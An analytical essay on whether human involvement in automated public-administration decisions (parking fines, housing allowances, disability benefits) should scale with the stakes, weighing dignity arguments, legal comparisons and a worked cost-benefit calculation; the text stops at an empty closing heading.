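# Should the duty to involve a human in automated decisions depend on what is at stake?

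## What the duty is, and the rules that compete to define it

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to decide individual matters, such as tax demands, fines, permits and benefit claims, or to help officials decide them. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 already had a category for acts that an authority produces with the help of automatic devices. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, the administrative lawyer Ferrari Zumbini compared eleven legal systems, including seven EU member states, the United Kingdom, China and the United States. She found some requirement of human supervision in all of them, but the rules range from a near ban on decisions without human intervention to a broad acceptance of automation with checks afterwards. Lawmakers still disagree about when a person must take part, and in particular whether that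 should depend on how much the affected person stands to lose.

Three invented cases illustrate the question of who must look at an automated decision before it takes effect. A housing office's software compares an applicant's income and rent with the limits in the rules and grants a monthly housing allowance. A city's software matches a number plate to the car's registered keeper and issues an 80-euro parking fine. A benefits agency's software finds that a recipient no longer meets the conditions for a disability benefit worth 9,000 euros a year, and withdraws it.

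Real systems closely resemble all three cases. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), drawing on a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, describes a system that decides housing benefits by fixed rules, using a simple linear regression to calculate the amount from income and cost limits. Spain has had a state centre for automated traffic reports since 2007, and according to *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* (Cerrillo Martínez, 2026), it has processed more than twenty million speeding reports automatically. The closest match to the disability case is in Idaho, which used an automated program to calculate benefits for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state refused to disclose the code, calling it a trade secret. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis)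 reports that a federal court held that the refusal violated constitutional due process. The court also required the state to provide a human representative to help applicants contest the outcome.

Sanctions and social benefits are the standard test cases, partly because authorities already automate so many of these decisions. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) lists tax administration and social security among the main areas of use in both Italy and the Netherlands. Such decisions are attractive to automate because they come in large numbers and often follow from fixed criteria. They can also do serious harm. De Bellis compared a tax penalty, a benefit-fraud alert and a predictive-policing measure because technology seems most able to affect people's rights when the outcome goes against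 them. Fines and benefits cover nearly the whole range of harm, from a small traffic fine to the loss of the income a household lives on.

The two fields also overlap. In De Bellis's benefit case, a data-mining algorithm flags an unemployed person as a potential fraudster, and the authority demands proof that she is out of work. If she has none, she must repay the benefit and pay a penalty. In Spain, losing unemployment benefit can itself be the punishment. In an order reproduced in the official gazette (BOE, 2016), a court describes ending the benefit as the maximum sanction available and doubts whether it is proportionate for an offence that the law classes as serious rather than very serious. A legislator who wanted one rule for fines and another for benefits would first have to decide whether such a withdrawal counts as a fine or as a decision about benefits.

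### Forms of human involvement

Ferrari Zumbini sorts human supervision by when it happens. Before deployment, people design, approve and test the algorithm. During operation, they monitor it and can step in. People can also review the software's output before the authority issues its final decision. She calls this last kind *ex post*, which is slightly misleading because the review comes after the output but before the decision affects the citizen. Authorities can combine all three.

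Supervision before deployment, and most supervision during operation, is system oversight, in which people design, test, sample and correct the system without considering each case. For the parking fine, an engineer might test the plate recognition on a set of photographs, and an auditor might check two hundred fines a month for mistakes. They may never see a particular driver's fine.

A human decision requires more, namely that a person considers the individual case and has both the authority and the information to depart from what the software suggests. Reviewing the output counts only if both conditions hold, and a signature alone does not meet them. Austrian procedural law generally requires an authorised official to approve written decisions by signing them; Ferrari Zumbini regards the signature as a formality that nonetheless shows who is responsible. An official who signs the withdrawal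 of the disability benefit without access to the medical file has accepted responsibility for it but has not made a human decision.

A decision is fully automated if nobody has considered the individual case before it takes effect. Spain is unusual in having a statutory definition, which is worded slightly differently. According to Cerrillo Martínez, it defines an automated act as one that the administration performs entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, and without the direct intervention of a public employee. The two definitions normally cover the same decisions, but they can give different results when an official releases five hundred notices with one click, because she has arguably intervened without considering any individual case.

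Human review on request means that a person looks at the case only after the affected person objects or asks. This usually happens once the decision is in force, so a fully automated decision may well be open to human review afterwards. Review can also happen earlier. In Austria, according to Ferrari Zumbini, the recipient must be able to halt the automated process and have a human assessment replace the computerised one before the authority adopts the measure.

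Many writers prefer to describe human involvement in terms of a "loop". In *Reserva de humanidad y Administraciones Públicas*, Pedraza Córdoba describes a human as "in the loop" when the system's output is one element in an official's judgement, "on the loop" when the system makes a recommendation, and "out of the loop" when a person is involved only on appeal. Others use "on the loop" to mean that a person watches the system while it runs, so the phrases are unclear unless the writer also explains what the person does and when.

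It is also not always obvious that a decision has taken effect. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a hypothetical restaurant owner, whose story is based mainly on a real Dutch case. She applies for a pandemic bonus through an online platform, which ends on a page stating that she does not qualify. The platform gives no reasons and does not let her correct the form or apply again. When she asks the responsible office, staff tell her that the page was the formal refusal. The national experts whom Conticelli compares differed on how to classify such a page. If it is the decision, the refusal took effect without anyone considering her case, but if it is a preliminary step, an official still has to decide.

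### What "stakes" can mean

The stakes of a decision are how badly a wrong decision would harm the affected person. This depends on how large the loss is, how long it lasts, how reversible it is and what means the person has. Lawyers and officials also use the word more narrowly or more widely, which can change how the same decisions rank by stakes.

The sum of money is the easiest to measure. By that standard, 9,000 euros a year, or 45,000 over five years, outranks a single 80-euro parking fine. The housing allowance is less straightforward, because an application can be approved for the wrong amount. If the software sets the allowance 30 euros a month too low, the applicant loses 360 euros in a year, more than four times the parking fine.

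Ranking decisions by the right they affect can produce the opposite order from ranking them by the amount of money involved. De Bellis reports that German law would treat the repayment of a benefit and an accusation of benefit fraud differently. The claimant bears the burden of proof in a dispute over repayment, but if she is accused of fraud, she is presumed innocent and the prosecution must prove its case. A small penalty for dishonesty may therefore count as more serious than a much larger demand to repay money paid in error.

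Reversibility depends on what has happened by the time somebody corrects the mistake. The city can refund 80 euros and leave the driver roughly where she was. The benefits agency can pay a year's arrears of 9,000 euros, but that does not restore a tenancy the recipient lost in the meantime or the care she went without. If the agency notices within a week, the same wrongful withdrawal may have done little damage.

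Stakes can also be measured against the person's means. Eighty euros is one per cent of a monthly income of 8,000 euros and ten per cent of an income of 800. The disability benefit may supplement a salary or be nearly everything a person has. To measure stakes this way, an authority needs to know people's circumstances, and a parking department ordinarily has no reason to hold such data.

The total over all cases describes the system rather than any one decision. Cerrillo Martínez points out that faulty design or poor data can spread damage widely when an automated system decides for large numbers of people. If a city or state issued twenty million fines of 80 euros and one in a hundred was wrong, 200,000 drivers would be wrongly fined a total of 16 million euros, as much as almost 1,800 disability benefits pay out in a year. The parking software could then be the most consequential of the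 three systems, although each of its decisions involves the least money.

### The competing rules

A uniform rule requires the same human involvement whatever the stakes. In the strict version, a person decides every case, even a parking fine. Ferrari Zumbini reads Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence as coming close to this. A less demanding version could require only system oversight.

A proportional rule requires more human involvement as the stakes rise. A threshold rule is a proportional rule with a single step. It imposes no duty below a stated level of significance and the full duty above it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses a threshold, since its protection applies to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects.

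A proportional rule can have several levels, each with a different form of human involvement, as in Canada's four-level rule for federal bodies. Under such a rule, an official might review a sample of the least serious decisions, check the doubtful ones in the middle, and make all of the most serious ones. Pedraza Córdoba's proposal is similar in that it treats human intervention as a continuum and ties safeguards to risk.

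Other legislators base the duty on discretion, an authority's legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes, rather than on the stakes. Under this rule, which is roughly the German position, software may decide when the law allows only one correct answer, but a person must decide whenever the law leaves a choice. Huergo Lora, in *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública*, describes rule-bound decisions as those in which the official has neither the need nor the power to choose among alternatives.

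The remaining candidate rule requires a person to consider any decision with an adverse outcome, such as one to refuse, withdraw or reduce something, or to charge or punish someone. Software may grant or approve requests without a person. De Bellis finds a rule of this type in China, where the law forbids unfavourable decisions based on technology alone, without human oversight.

The table applies each rule to the running cases. It assumes a strict uniform rule, a threshold at a likely loss of 1,000 euros a year, a graded rule with the three steps just described, and fixed criteria that leave the authority no discretion in any of the cases.

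| Rule | Housing allowance granted | 80-euro parking fine | Disability benefit withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides |
| Threshold | Nobody, unless an error could cost over 1,000 euros a year | Nobody | A person decides |
| Graded | A person checks doubtful cases | A person samples | A person decides |
| Discretion | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
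| Adverse outcome | Nobody | A person decides | A person decides |

The discretion rule would give a different result in the disability case if the law let the agency choose whether to withdraw the benefit, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Conticelli's two hypothetical cases illustrate that discretion and stakes vary independently. The authority appears to have almost no choice about the restaurant bonus, yet the bonus might decide whether the owner's business survives. In the other case, someone applies for a licence for a kiosk selling newspapers and maps, and the local authority weighs the needs of the area against the applicant's qualifications, with AI supplying only an opinion. Conticelli adds that even the bonus may be less rule-bound than it looks, because a limited budget can constrain who receives it.

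A proportional rule can still leave people in low-stakes cases with a remedy. It determines who must review a decision before it takes effect, and a legislator can allow objections and appeals whatever the stakes. Ferrari Zumbini found none among the eleven legal systems that exempts decisions made by machines from review in court. Review inside the administration varies more. In De Bellis's tax case, French, German and Dutch taxpayers must first take their complaint to the tax authority, and the Dutch authority then considers the matter afresh. Austria excludes review by the tax authority and sends the taxpayer to the Federal Fiscal Court.

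According to Ferrari Zumbini, British common law does not require an employee to check every decision issued in bulk, but it does expect quality control, sampling, or at least an appeal to a human being. Where the safeguard is an appeal, a driver who writes in to say that the car in the photograph is not hers gets a person to review her 80-euro fine. She has to notice the mistake and contest it herself, though, and no one reviews the fines that go uncontested.

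## The argument from dignity, and whether dignity allows degrees

Defenders of a strict uniform rule think that a fully automated parking fine wrongs the driver even when it is correct. In their view the wrong lies in how the city decided, so the amount has nothing to do with it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When only a machine judges a person, the state treats that person as an object.
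2. Treating people as objects denies them the respect that human dignity requires.
3. The state owes that respect to everyone equally.
4. Therefore the duty to involve a human cannot depend on the sum involved.

Equal respect alone does not rule out a threshold based on stakes. It requires the city to treat one driver like another, and the city does so if it automates all decisions on 80-euro fines but has a human decide before anyone loses a disability benefit. To rule out thresholds, a defender of the uniform rule must also show that machine judgment treats people as objects even in minor cases, and that no saving of time or money could justify it.

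### The object formula

The talk of objects comes from German constitutional law. The Basic Law, Germany's post-war constitution, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 1956 the lawyer Günter Dürig wrote that the state infringes human dignity when it degrades a particular person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Lawyers call this test the object formula. It draws heavily on Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means.

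German courts weigh most constitutional rights against other aims, so a law may restrict property or free speech if the restriction is proportionate. They do not weigh dignity this way. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state, under certain conditions, to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts the court's objection that the state would be treating people as objects while depriving them of their rights. The lives the state might have saved on the ground did not outweigh the passengers' dignity.

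A defender of the uniform rule needs that refusal to weigh. But a right that never yields must be narrow, or the state could hardly collect taxes. The Constitutional Court had made a similar point in a 1970 judgment on telephone tapping. It said that people are often objects of the law, since they must obey it whatever their own interests, and that the formula can only indicate where to look for a violation. A parking fine is hard to compare with shooting down the hijacked aircraft, because the driver could have avoided the fine by reading the sign, while the passengers could have done nothing to escape the missile.

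Anyone who thinks that parking software violates dignity therefore has to explain what a human would add. Writers on automated decisions have offered several explanations, which support different rules.

### What the human is supposed to add

The Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé (2025), in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*, starts from the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That right includes a hearing and a statement of reasons, and he says it also obliges the authority to weigh everything relevant with due care. He concludes that the law should reserve some matters for people, which he calls a *reserva de humanidad*. The model is the Spanish civil service law that reserves certain public powers for career officials.

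Ponce Solé's main grounds are that machines lack empathy and cannot reason by abduction, which is the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for forming a hypothesis that would explain the facts at hand. Suppose the recipient of the disability benefit misses two medical assessments. The software records the absences, but an official who notices a hospital's address on her last letter might guess that she was in hospital at the time, and phone to ask. Ponce Solé links abduction to empathy because the official has to see an individual case from the point of view of the person in it.

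The claim about abduction is outdated. Current language models readily suggest explanations for facts that nobody programmed them to expect, and one of them might well propose the hospital. But good guesses would not settle whether such a system understands the recipient or cares what happens to her. Ponce Solé leaves room for revision, since *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024) bases the restriction on the present state of the technology and on the precautionary principle.

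His grounds lead to a rule that requires a human only where a decision involves discretion, which is neither uniform nor proportional to the stakes. Software could withdraw a benefit of 9,000 euros a year if the criteria are fixed, while an official would have to consider a 50-euro hardship grant that the law leaves to the authority's judgment.

The right to a hearing may extend beyond that line. Ponce Solé criticises the EU's travel authorisation system for visa-exempt visitors because the regulation guarantees them reasons and an appeal after a refusal, but no hearing before it. He also thinks that a human must consider and answer what people say at a hearing. The recipient of the disability benefit has just as much to say when the law is rigid, since she can still dispute the facts. By this reasoning, a human should be involved in every adverse decision that depends on disputed facts,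 whatever the amount.

A different answer concerns who may judge whom. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American legal scholars, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Unlike a judge, software can never become a defendant, so this objection would remain even if the software made no mistakes. The philosopher John Tasioulas raises a similar concern in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, where he asks whether better decisions by AI could show the reciprocity and solidarity possible when "one human stands in judgment over another human".

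Taken literally, role reversal favours a uniform rule, because parking officials can get parking tickets too. But the driver may already have much of what role reversal is meant to secure, because the councillors who set the fine and the engineers who built the software park in the same streets. Role reversal matters more when a decision condemns someone, and an accusation of benefit fraud implies far more about a person's character than a parking notice does. It therefore supports a proportional rule better than a uniform one, provided that the stakes include the gravity of the accusation as well as the money.

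In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who writes on law and fairness, defends human judgment for the sake of individual justice. By this he means that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A statistical model does little but generalise. Huq doubts that this distinguishes machines from people, because programmers can give an algorithm facts about the individual, and human officials rely on generalisations all the time.

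Huq does accept that the kind of evidence can matter when the state assigns responsibility for something in the past. He uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop displays a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour.

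The same difference arises in benefit cases. If seven in ten claimants with a certain profile have been overpaid in the past, the profile gives the agency a reason to look into a claimant's file. It would give the same reason even if she had reported every euro, whereas her payslips would not. Huq thinks that the state has the interest here, because penalties deter only if they depend on what people do. That seems too narrow, since a claimant whom the agency penalises for her profile can object on her own behalf that honest reporting would not have saved her.

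Individual justice, understood this way, applies to small and large decisions alike, so it supports a uniform rule about the evidence a decision rests on. A clear photograph of the number plate satisfies this rule even if nobody looks at it, but an official who relies on the profile breaks the rule. A person is needed when the decisive fact is missing from the data, like the stay in hospital, and that can happen in small decisions as well as large ones.

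Another reason to involve a human is that someone can then answer for the decision. *Undermining human agency and democratic infrastructures* links this to human agency, arguing that because people have traditionally taken part in the state's decisions, its conduct could always be explained by their reasons, even when it violated human rights. Huq replies that people also choose an algorithm's purpose, data and design, so they still supply the reasons, but earlier. He adds that officials often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, routinely gives no explanation when it declines to hear an appeal.

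His reply works only if somebody can still recover the reasons when a citizen asks for them. France's Constitutional Council required this in 2018, in a decision that Ponce Solé discusses. An authority must be able to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. It may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control. The requirement applies whatever the sum at stake, so it supports a uniform duty. But an authority could meet it through good system oversight and an informed person available by telephone, without having an official decide every fine.

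### Equal status and unequal procedures

Proportionalists reply that if giving people a lesser procedure for a smaller loss insulted their dignity, many long-accepted procedures run by human officials would insult it too. A defendant who faces prison gets an oral hearing, while a motorist who contests a fine may get only a letter. Courts have developed scales for matching hearings to what is at stake. This does not treat the motorist as a lesser person than the defendant, because she would get the same hearing if she faced the same charge. Huq also points out that a legislature can change the rights of millions of people without hearing any of them individually.

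This reply is weak on the question of who decides which losses are modest. A benefit cut of 60 euros a month comes to 720 euros a year, which is below a threshold of 1,000 euros for human involvement. For someone living on 800 euros a month, the cut is 7.5 per cent of her income, and she may have to spend less on food. Most of the officials who write the scale will earn enough that losing 720 euros a year would only be a nuisance. She then gets no human decision because better-off people have classed her loss as minor, and that does look like a failure of equal respect.

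This is a serious objection to thresholds in euros, but a weaker one to proportional rules in general, since the stakes include the person's means. A benefits agency usually knows a claimant's income, so it could express the threshold as a share of that income or send every cut in a subsistence benefit to an official. A parking department would have to wait for the driver to report hardship. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, so the drivers for whom 80 euros matters most may be the least likely to report it.

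A uniform rule avoids the problem because nobody has to measure hardship. That is probably the best argument for the rule, but it would be much weaker if hardship could be measured well. The argument also assumes that the official actually reads the file.

### Whom does a speed camera insult?

Speed cameras and form letters are a fair test of the claim that automated decisions treat people as objects, because both are older than the present debate. A speed camera applies a limit that people set and signposted, and it applies that limit to everyone. It is not obvious that a police officer with a radar gun would show the driver more respect. A form letter may be brusque, but someone who receives a tax reminder does not normally need the tax office to have thought about her in particular.

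Huq uses speed limits to argue that a human would often have nothing to contribute. A limit of 50 miles an hour is a closed rule because only the speed matters, and the legislator has deliberately excluded most other considerations that a command to drive reasonably would leave open. The argument is convincing for disputes about the rule itself, but an authority can also apply a closed rule to the wrong person. Software may misread a plate, or a thief may have copied it. The law may well also excuse a driver who stopped where stopping is banned because a pedestrian had collapsed in front of her.

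Suppose she writes to the city to explain and receives a second form letter repeating the first. Nothing she says can now affect the outcome, however true it is. This comes much closer to Dürig's idea than the original fine did. The remedy is a human who reads her letter and can cancel the fine, and she should have that whatever the amount. Dignity thus supports a uniform minimum of human review on request more convincingly than it supports a human decision before every fine. A legislator can add stronger duties above that minimum as the stakes rise.

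An official with 400 files to get through in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open it. If she signs them unread, the driver gets no more consideration than with the camera and software alone, and the signature gives a false impression, which the software would not, that somebody considered the driver's case. A strict uniform rule without enough staff would produce many of these signatures.

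Even an attentive official can harm a person's dignity. Huq describes how a person in a mass system may face a powerful stranger who goes through her failings, ranks her quickly and may simply dislike her. A machine's indifference could be a relief by comparison. He mentions a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they did not "feel judged", and suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might prefer a machine for the same reason. This is only a suggestion, and experiments with affected people are a better guide to what they find respectful. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that human contact is always more dignified.

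### Huq's case against the right, and the replies

Huq argues against any general right to a human decision. He considers systems that handle many cases and have enough historical data to make useful predictions, such as those for welfare and bail, and he assumes that something material is at stake for the person. His argument therefore counts against proportional rules as much as strict uniform ones, because if it succeeds, the recipient of the disability benefit has no right to a human decision either.

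He first considers accuracy. He says American law promises a process that keeps errors at an acceptable level over all cases, not a correct decision for each person. He reads the evidence as showing that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, so someone who wants a human for the sake of accuracy may be asking for a less accurate decision. He is also unpersuaded by the wish to take part for its own sake. He thinks it may reflect what people happen to be used to, and that their children may find automated decisions ordinary.

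The hardest case for Huq comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq asks what would happen if everyone in her position could have a human review. People with honest complaints would use it, but so would people the machine had rightly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. The reviewer cannot reliably tell the two groups apart, so she will correct some errors and introduce others, and a benefit that goes to the wrong person may not reach somebody who needs it.

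Huq cites American sentencing as evidence that human discretion can do harm. He treats the federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm, which the Supreme Court made advisory instead of binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. As Huq acknowledges, greater variation does not by itself show that more sentences were wrong. The comparison is also limited because a judge who departs from a guideline is doing something different from an official who checks whether a claimant's records belong to someone else.

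Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The authority would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards of performance and satisfy requirements of due process, privacy and equality that he leaves for later work. A person would ask whether the system that judged her was flawed, as well as whether it got her case wrong. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the general idea that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Langford (2020) likewise wants human-rights critics of automation to compare the failures of machines with those of people.

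Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from human failings, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of error rates omits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process. They want this right in addition to oversight of the system, so they can accept that Huq's audits are valuable.

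Even if an audit had found an error rate of one per cent and everyone had agreed that this was acceptable, Catherine Taylor would still have had no housing assistance, and the agency would still have been relying on a false record. Huq observes that criminal courts also tolerate some mistakes, since they convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. But those courts let a convicted person appeal, and they don't treat a low average error rate as an answer to that person's complaint. An authority can likewise accept Huq's point about averages and still give Taylor a person to contact about the error.

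Huq's answer is also incomplete on dignity itself. He distrusts the word, citing a survey that found five meanings of it in the US Supreme Court's opinions. But he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on a citizen's allegiance rests on her taking part as an equal. Huq says only that he is not persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations. His article gives readers who accept that requirement no reason to change their minds, though Allan's principle would not settle whether a parking fine needs an official's involvement or only a chance to object.

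In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany (2023) examines how new human rights have won recognition in the past and whether this one fits the pattern. He looks for moral claims, an analysis of the problem that the right would solve, and broad political support. The moral claims he reports in *From digital rights to international human rights* include objections to the lack of accountability, the exclusion of people from decisions about them, and the loss of dignity when algorithms without empathy deal with people's "data shadows" instead of the people themselves. He concludes that the right is well on its way to recognition as a human right.

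This does not refute Huq, since governments can recognise a right for poor reasons, and Shany says that he offers no new theory of which rights are justified. But Shany's account helps with the question of degrees. Human rights are universal in that everyone has them, but they need not apply to every decision, and most allow restrictions. The Council of Europe's data protection convention, one of his examples, protects everyone against automated decisions that *significantly* affect them. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right, and describes it as covering "important decisions", such as those on housing loans and court rulings. The driver and the benefit recipient would both have this right equally, though the driver may never have occasion to use it.

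### Giving up the human for a faster answer

An applicant for a housing allowance may prefer an automated answer today to an official's answer in six weeks. If machine judgment violated her dignity by treating her as an object, German law might not let her choose it. In 1981 the Federal Administrative Court held that peep shows violated the dignity of the women who performed in them, and that their consent made no difference. Denying the applicant a quick approval on the same basis would be strange, which is another reason to doubt that machine judgment violates dignity in every case.

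Shany treats inalienability as a mark of a human right, but people can keep a right and still choose not to use it in a particular case, as when they settle a lawsuit. What the applicant gives up depends on the form of the right, which he describes as unsettled. If the law bans automated decisions, she cannot give up anything. If it lets her opt out, she accepts an automated decision by saying nothing. If it lets her appeal to a human, she can see the result before deciding whether to appeal. European data protection law restricts automated decisions but makes an exception for consent, and in some cases it preserves her right to have a human intervene when she contests the outcome.

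Consent to an automated decision is less reassuring when the applicant urgently needs the money. The authority also controls how long a human decision takes, so it can make automation more attractive by understaffing the alternative. Huq cites research showing that people value their privacy differently depending on whether they would be selling it or paying to protect it, and that they accept small immediate rewards in return for lasting disadvantages. He uses these findings to question whether individual rights can restrain powerful organisations, but an applicant who gives up a human decision for a faster automated one could make the same mistakes.

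The authority could limit the waiver to approvals. Software would grant the allowance immediately if the application met the criteria and pass every other application to an official. The applicant would risk little beyond an error in the amount, which she could still contest. Some cities offer drivers a similar choice by discounting parking fines for those who pay early and drop their objections. A driver who accepts the discount on a mistaken fine loses less than 80 euros. The recipient of the disability benefit might also want to end weeks of uncertainty, but if she waives human involvement and the software is wrong, she loses 9,000 euros a year and perhaps her home. The agency should not accept her waiver before she has seen the proposed decision and the reasons for it.

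## The argument from administrative efficiency, with a worked calculation

Authorities argue that letting software settle routine cases benefits everyone in the queue, because people get decisions sooner, similar cases get similar outcomes, and officials have more time for difficult files. An applicant who prefers an automated answer today to an official's answer in six weeks is also making an efficiency argument, on her own behalf.

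### Volume, speed and staff time

Huergo Lora (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones públicas*, describes public authorities as permanently late and short of staff, with many employees busy with routine work, and he thinks citizens suffer serious harm as a result. Where the law dictates the outcome, a program can follow the same steps as an official and should reach the same result. He therefore calls automating such decisions "almost obligatory". Officials would supervise the program, help people use it and explain its results. They would also still classify the facts where that takes judgement, which he considers the real difficulty in many rule-bound cases.

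His main example is the Spanish retirement pension. According to Huergo Lora, in *Informe nacional de España*, new pensioners used to go months without income while the authority processed their claims, and an automated system called Alfa Premium has closed that gap. Official averages suggest shorter waits. Seguridad Social's *Tiempo medio de resolución de expedientes* (2018) appears to show September 2018 averages of about 5 days in Valencia and 32 in Toledo. INSS's *Ficha resumen de programas*, in the 2023 budget papers, gives 12 days nationally for a retirement pension and 60 for permanent incapacity. Some people may still have waited months. Even a few weeks without income can lead to an overdraft or late rent, and the back payment doesn't cover the bank's charges.

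The difference between Valencia and Toledo is also a problem of consistency. A resolution in the official gazette, BOE (2024), allows automated decisions on retirement, survivors' and childcare benefits and sets criteria for sharing cases among the provinces. Huergo Lora adds that assigning cases by workload stops provincial offices from developing their own interpretations of the law. But this gain doesn't require fully automated decisions, since an official in Valencia can decide a case from Toledo.

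According to INSS's *Informe Estadístico anual 2024*, Spain's National Social Security Institute resolved 2,282,233 benefit cases that year with 11,591 staff. An extra quarter of an hour on each case would take about 570,000 hours, or the work of some 360 people at 1,600 hours a year. That is 3 per cent of the staff, so volume alone is a weaker argument against human involvement in every case than it sounds. The argument is more persuasive for the annual increase in pensions, where officials would mostly be checking a multiplication. The institute was paying 10.3 million pensions at the end of 2024, and a quarter of an hour on each would occupy about 1,600 people, or 14 per cent of the staff.

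Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, automates rate adjustments of this kind and says that it can move the freed resources to advice and support. It also automatically cancels certain benefits if the customer does not respond to a request for information. That decision is less obviously routine, since the customer may be in hospital. Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a repost of Finnish news in simple language, reports that Kela had automated only about 20 per cent of its decision-making by February 2026. A new system costing almost 600 million euros should raise that to about 80 per cent. At ten euros each, the same money would buy about 60 million reviews by officials. The system will do other things as well, but to pay for itself through saved staff time alone, it would have to save as much time as those reviews would take.

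Authorities can also shorten queues by hiring. *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026), from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), reports that the agency issued more repayment decisions in late 2025 and early 2026, mainly because it had recruited more caseworkers. The agency's *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen* (2026) summarises an inspectorate's finding that the design of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and old IT systems all restrict automation at the agency.

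*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes a bolder proposal for the United States, where agencies now decide on licences by checking whether applicants meet fixed criteria. With machine learning, agencies could forecast each applicant's risk from hundreds of variables and decide by whether it exceeds a threshold. In a summary of the article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) list the benefits as accuracy, less human bias and efficiency, and advise agencies to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public. *Assessing Automated Administration*, by Coglianese and Lai, describes the failings of human decision-makers as well documented, and Langford also draws attention to them.

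Huergo Lora is more cautious about predictions than about fixed rules. He would accept a 10 per cent margin of error in a model that chooses whom to inspect, because an inspection that finds nothing leads to no penalty. He would not accept that margin in a binding decision on a doubtful case. The tolerable margin of error therefore depends on how an error affects the person.

### When a review pays

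A simple formula makes this more precise. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, *L* the harm of an uncorrected error and *c* the cost of a review. Reviewing every case pays when

*e × d × L > c*

The left side is the harm that an average review prevents. The US Supreme Court's balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs similar considerations without putting numbers on them.

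The values in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, that a reviewer corrects half of the errors, and that each review takes a quarter of an hour at 40 euros an hour, and so costs ten euros. Among 1,000 parking fines, 20 are wrong and the reviewer corrects ten. If each error does 80 euros of harm, the reviews prevent 800 euros of harm, or 0.80 euros per fine, at a cost of 10,000 euros. Among 1,000 withdrawals of the disability benefit, the reviewer also corrects ten errors, but each would have done 9,000 euros of harm, so the average review prevents 90 euros of harm for its ten-euro cost. Review breaks even when the harm per error is *c* / (*e* × *d*), which here is 10 / (0.02 × 0.5), or 1,000 euros. A legislator concerned with efficiency could therefore arrive at the 1,000-euro threshold used in the earlier comparison of rules.

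The threshold moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Errors in the software's decisions | Errors the reviewer corrects | Gain per fine reviewed | Gain per benefit case reviewed | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | €0.80 | €90 | €1,000 |
| 2% | 5% | €0.08 | €9 | €10,000 |
| 30% | 50% | €12 | €1,350 | €67 |

If reviewers correct only one error in twenty, reviewing the disability benefit is no longer worth the ten euros it costs. If the software gets 30 per cent of cases wrong, reviewing an 80-euro fine is worth the cost, although a city should probably stop using software that makes so many errors. The stakes alone therefore don't determine whether an official should review a case. The share of errors that reviewers correct matters just as much, and experiments are a better guide to it than the round figure of 50 per cent.

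The cost of a review may also rise with the stakes. An official can check a number plate quickly, but she may need an hour and a half to read a medical file, which brings the cost of the review to 60 euros. Reviewing the disability withdrawal is still worthwhile at 60 euros, but not if it takes three hours and costs 120. The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the remedies available. If the recipient would win an appeal after three months and receive her arrears, the earlier review would spare her three months without the benefit rather than a year.

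If the number of staff is fixed, the time an official spends on a review is taken from other work. A quarter of an hour spent on a parking fine costs the city ten euros in wages. If the same official could have spent it reviewing the withdrawal of a disability benefit, the city also loses the chance to prevent 90 euros of harm. Efficiency therefore favours a proportional rule over a uniform one, because it frees staff for hard cases. The argument fails if the authority responds to automation by cutting the officials' posts.

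### Wrong reversals and waiting times

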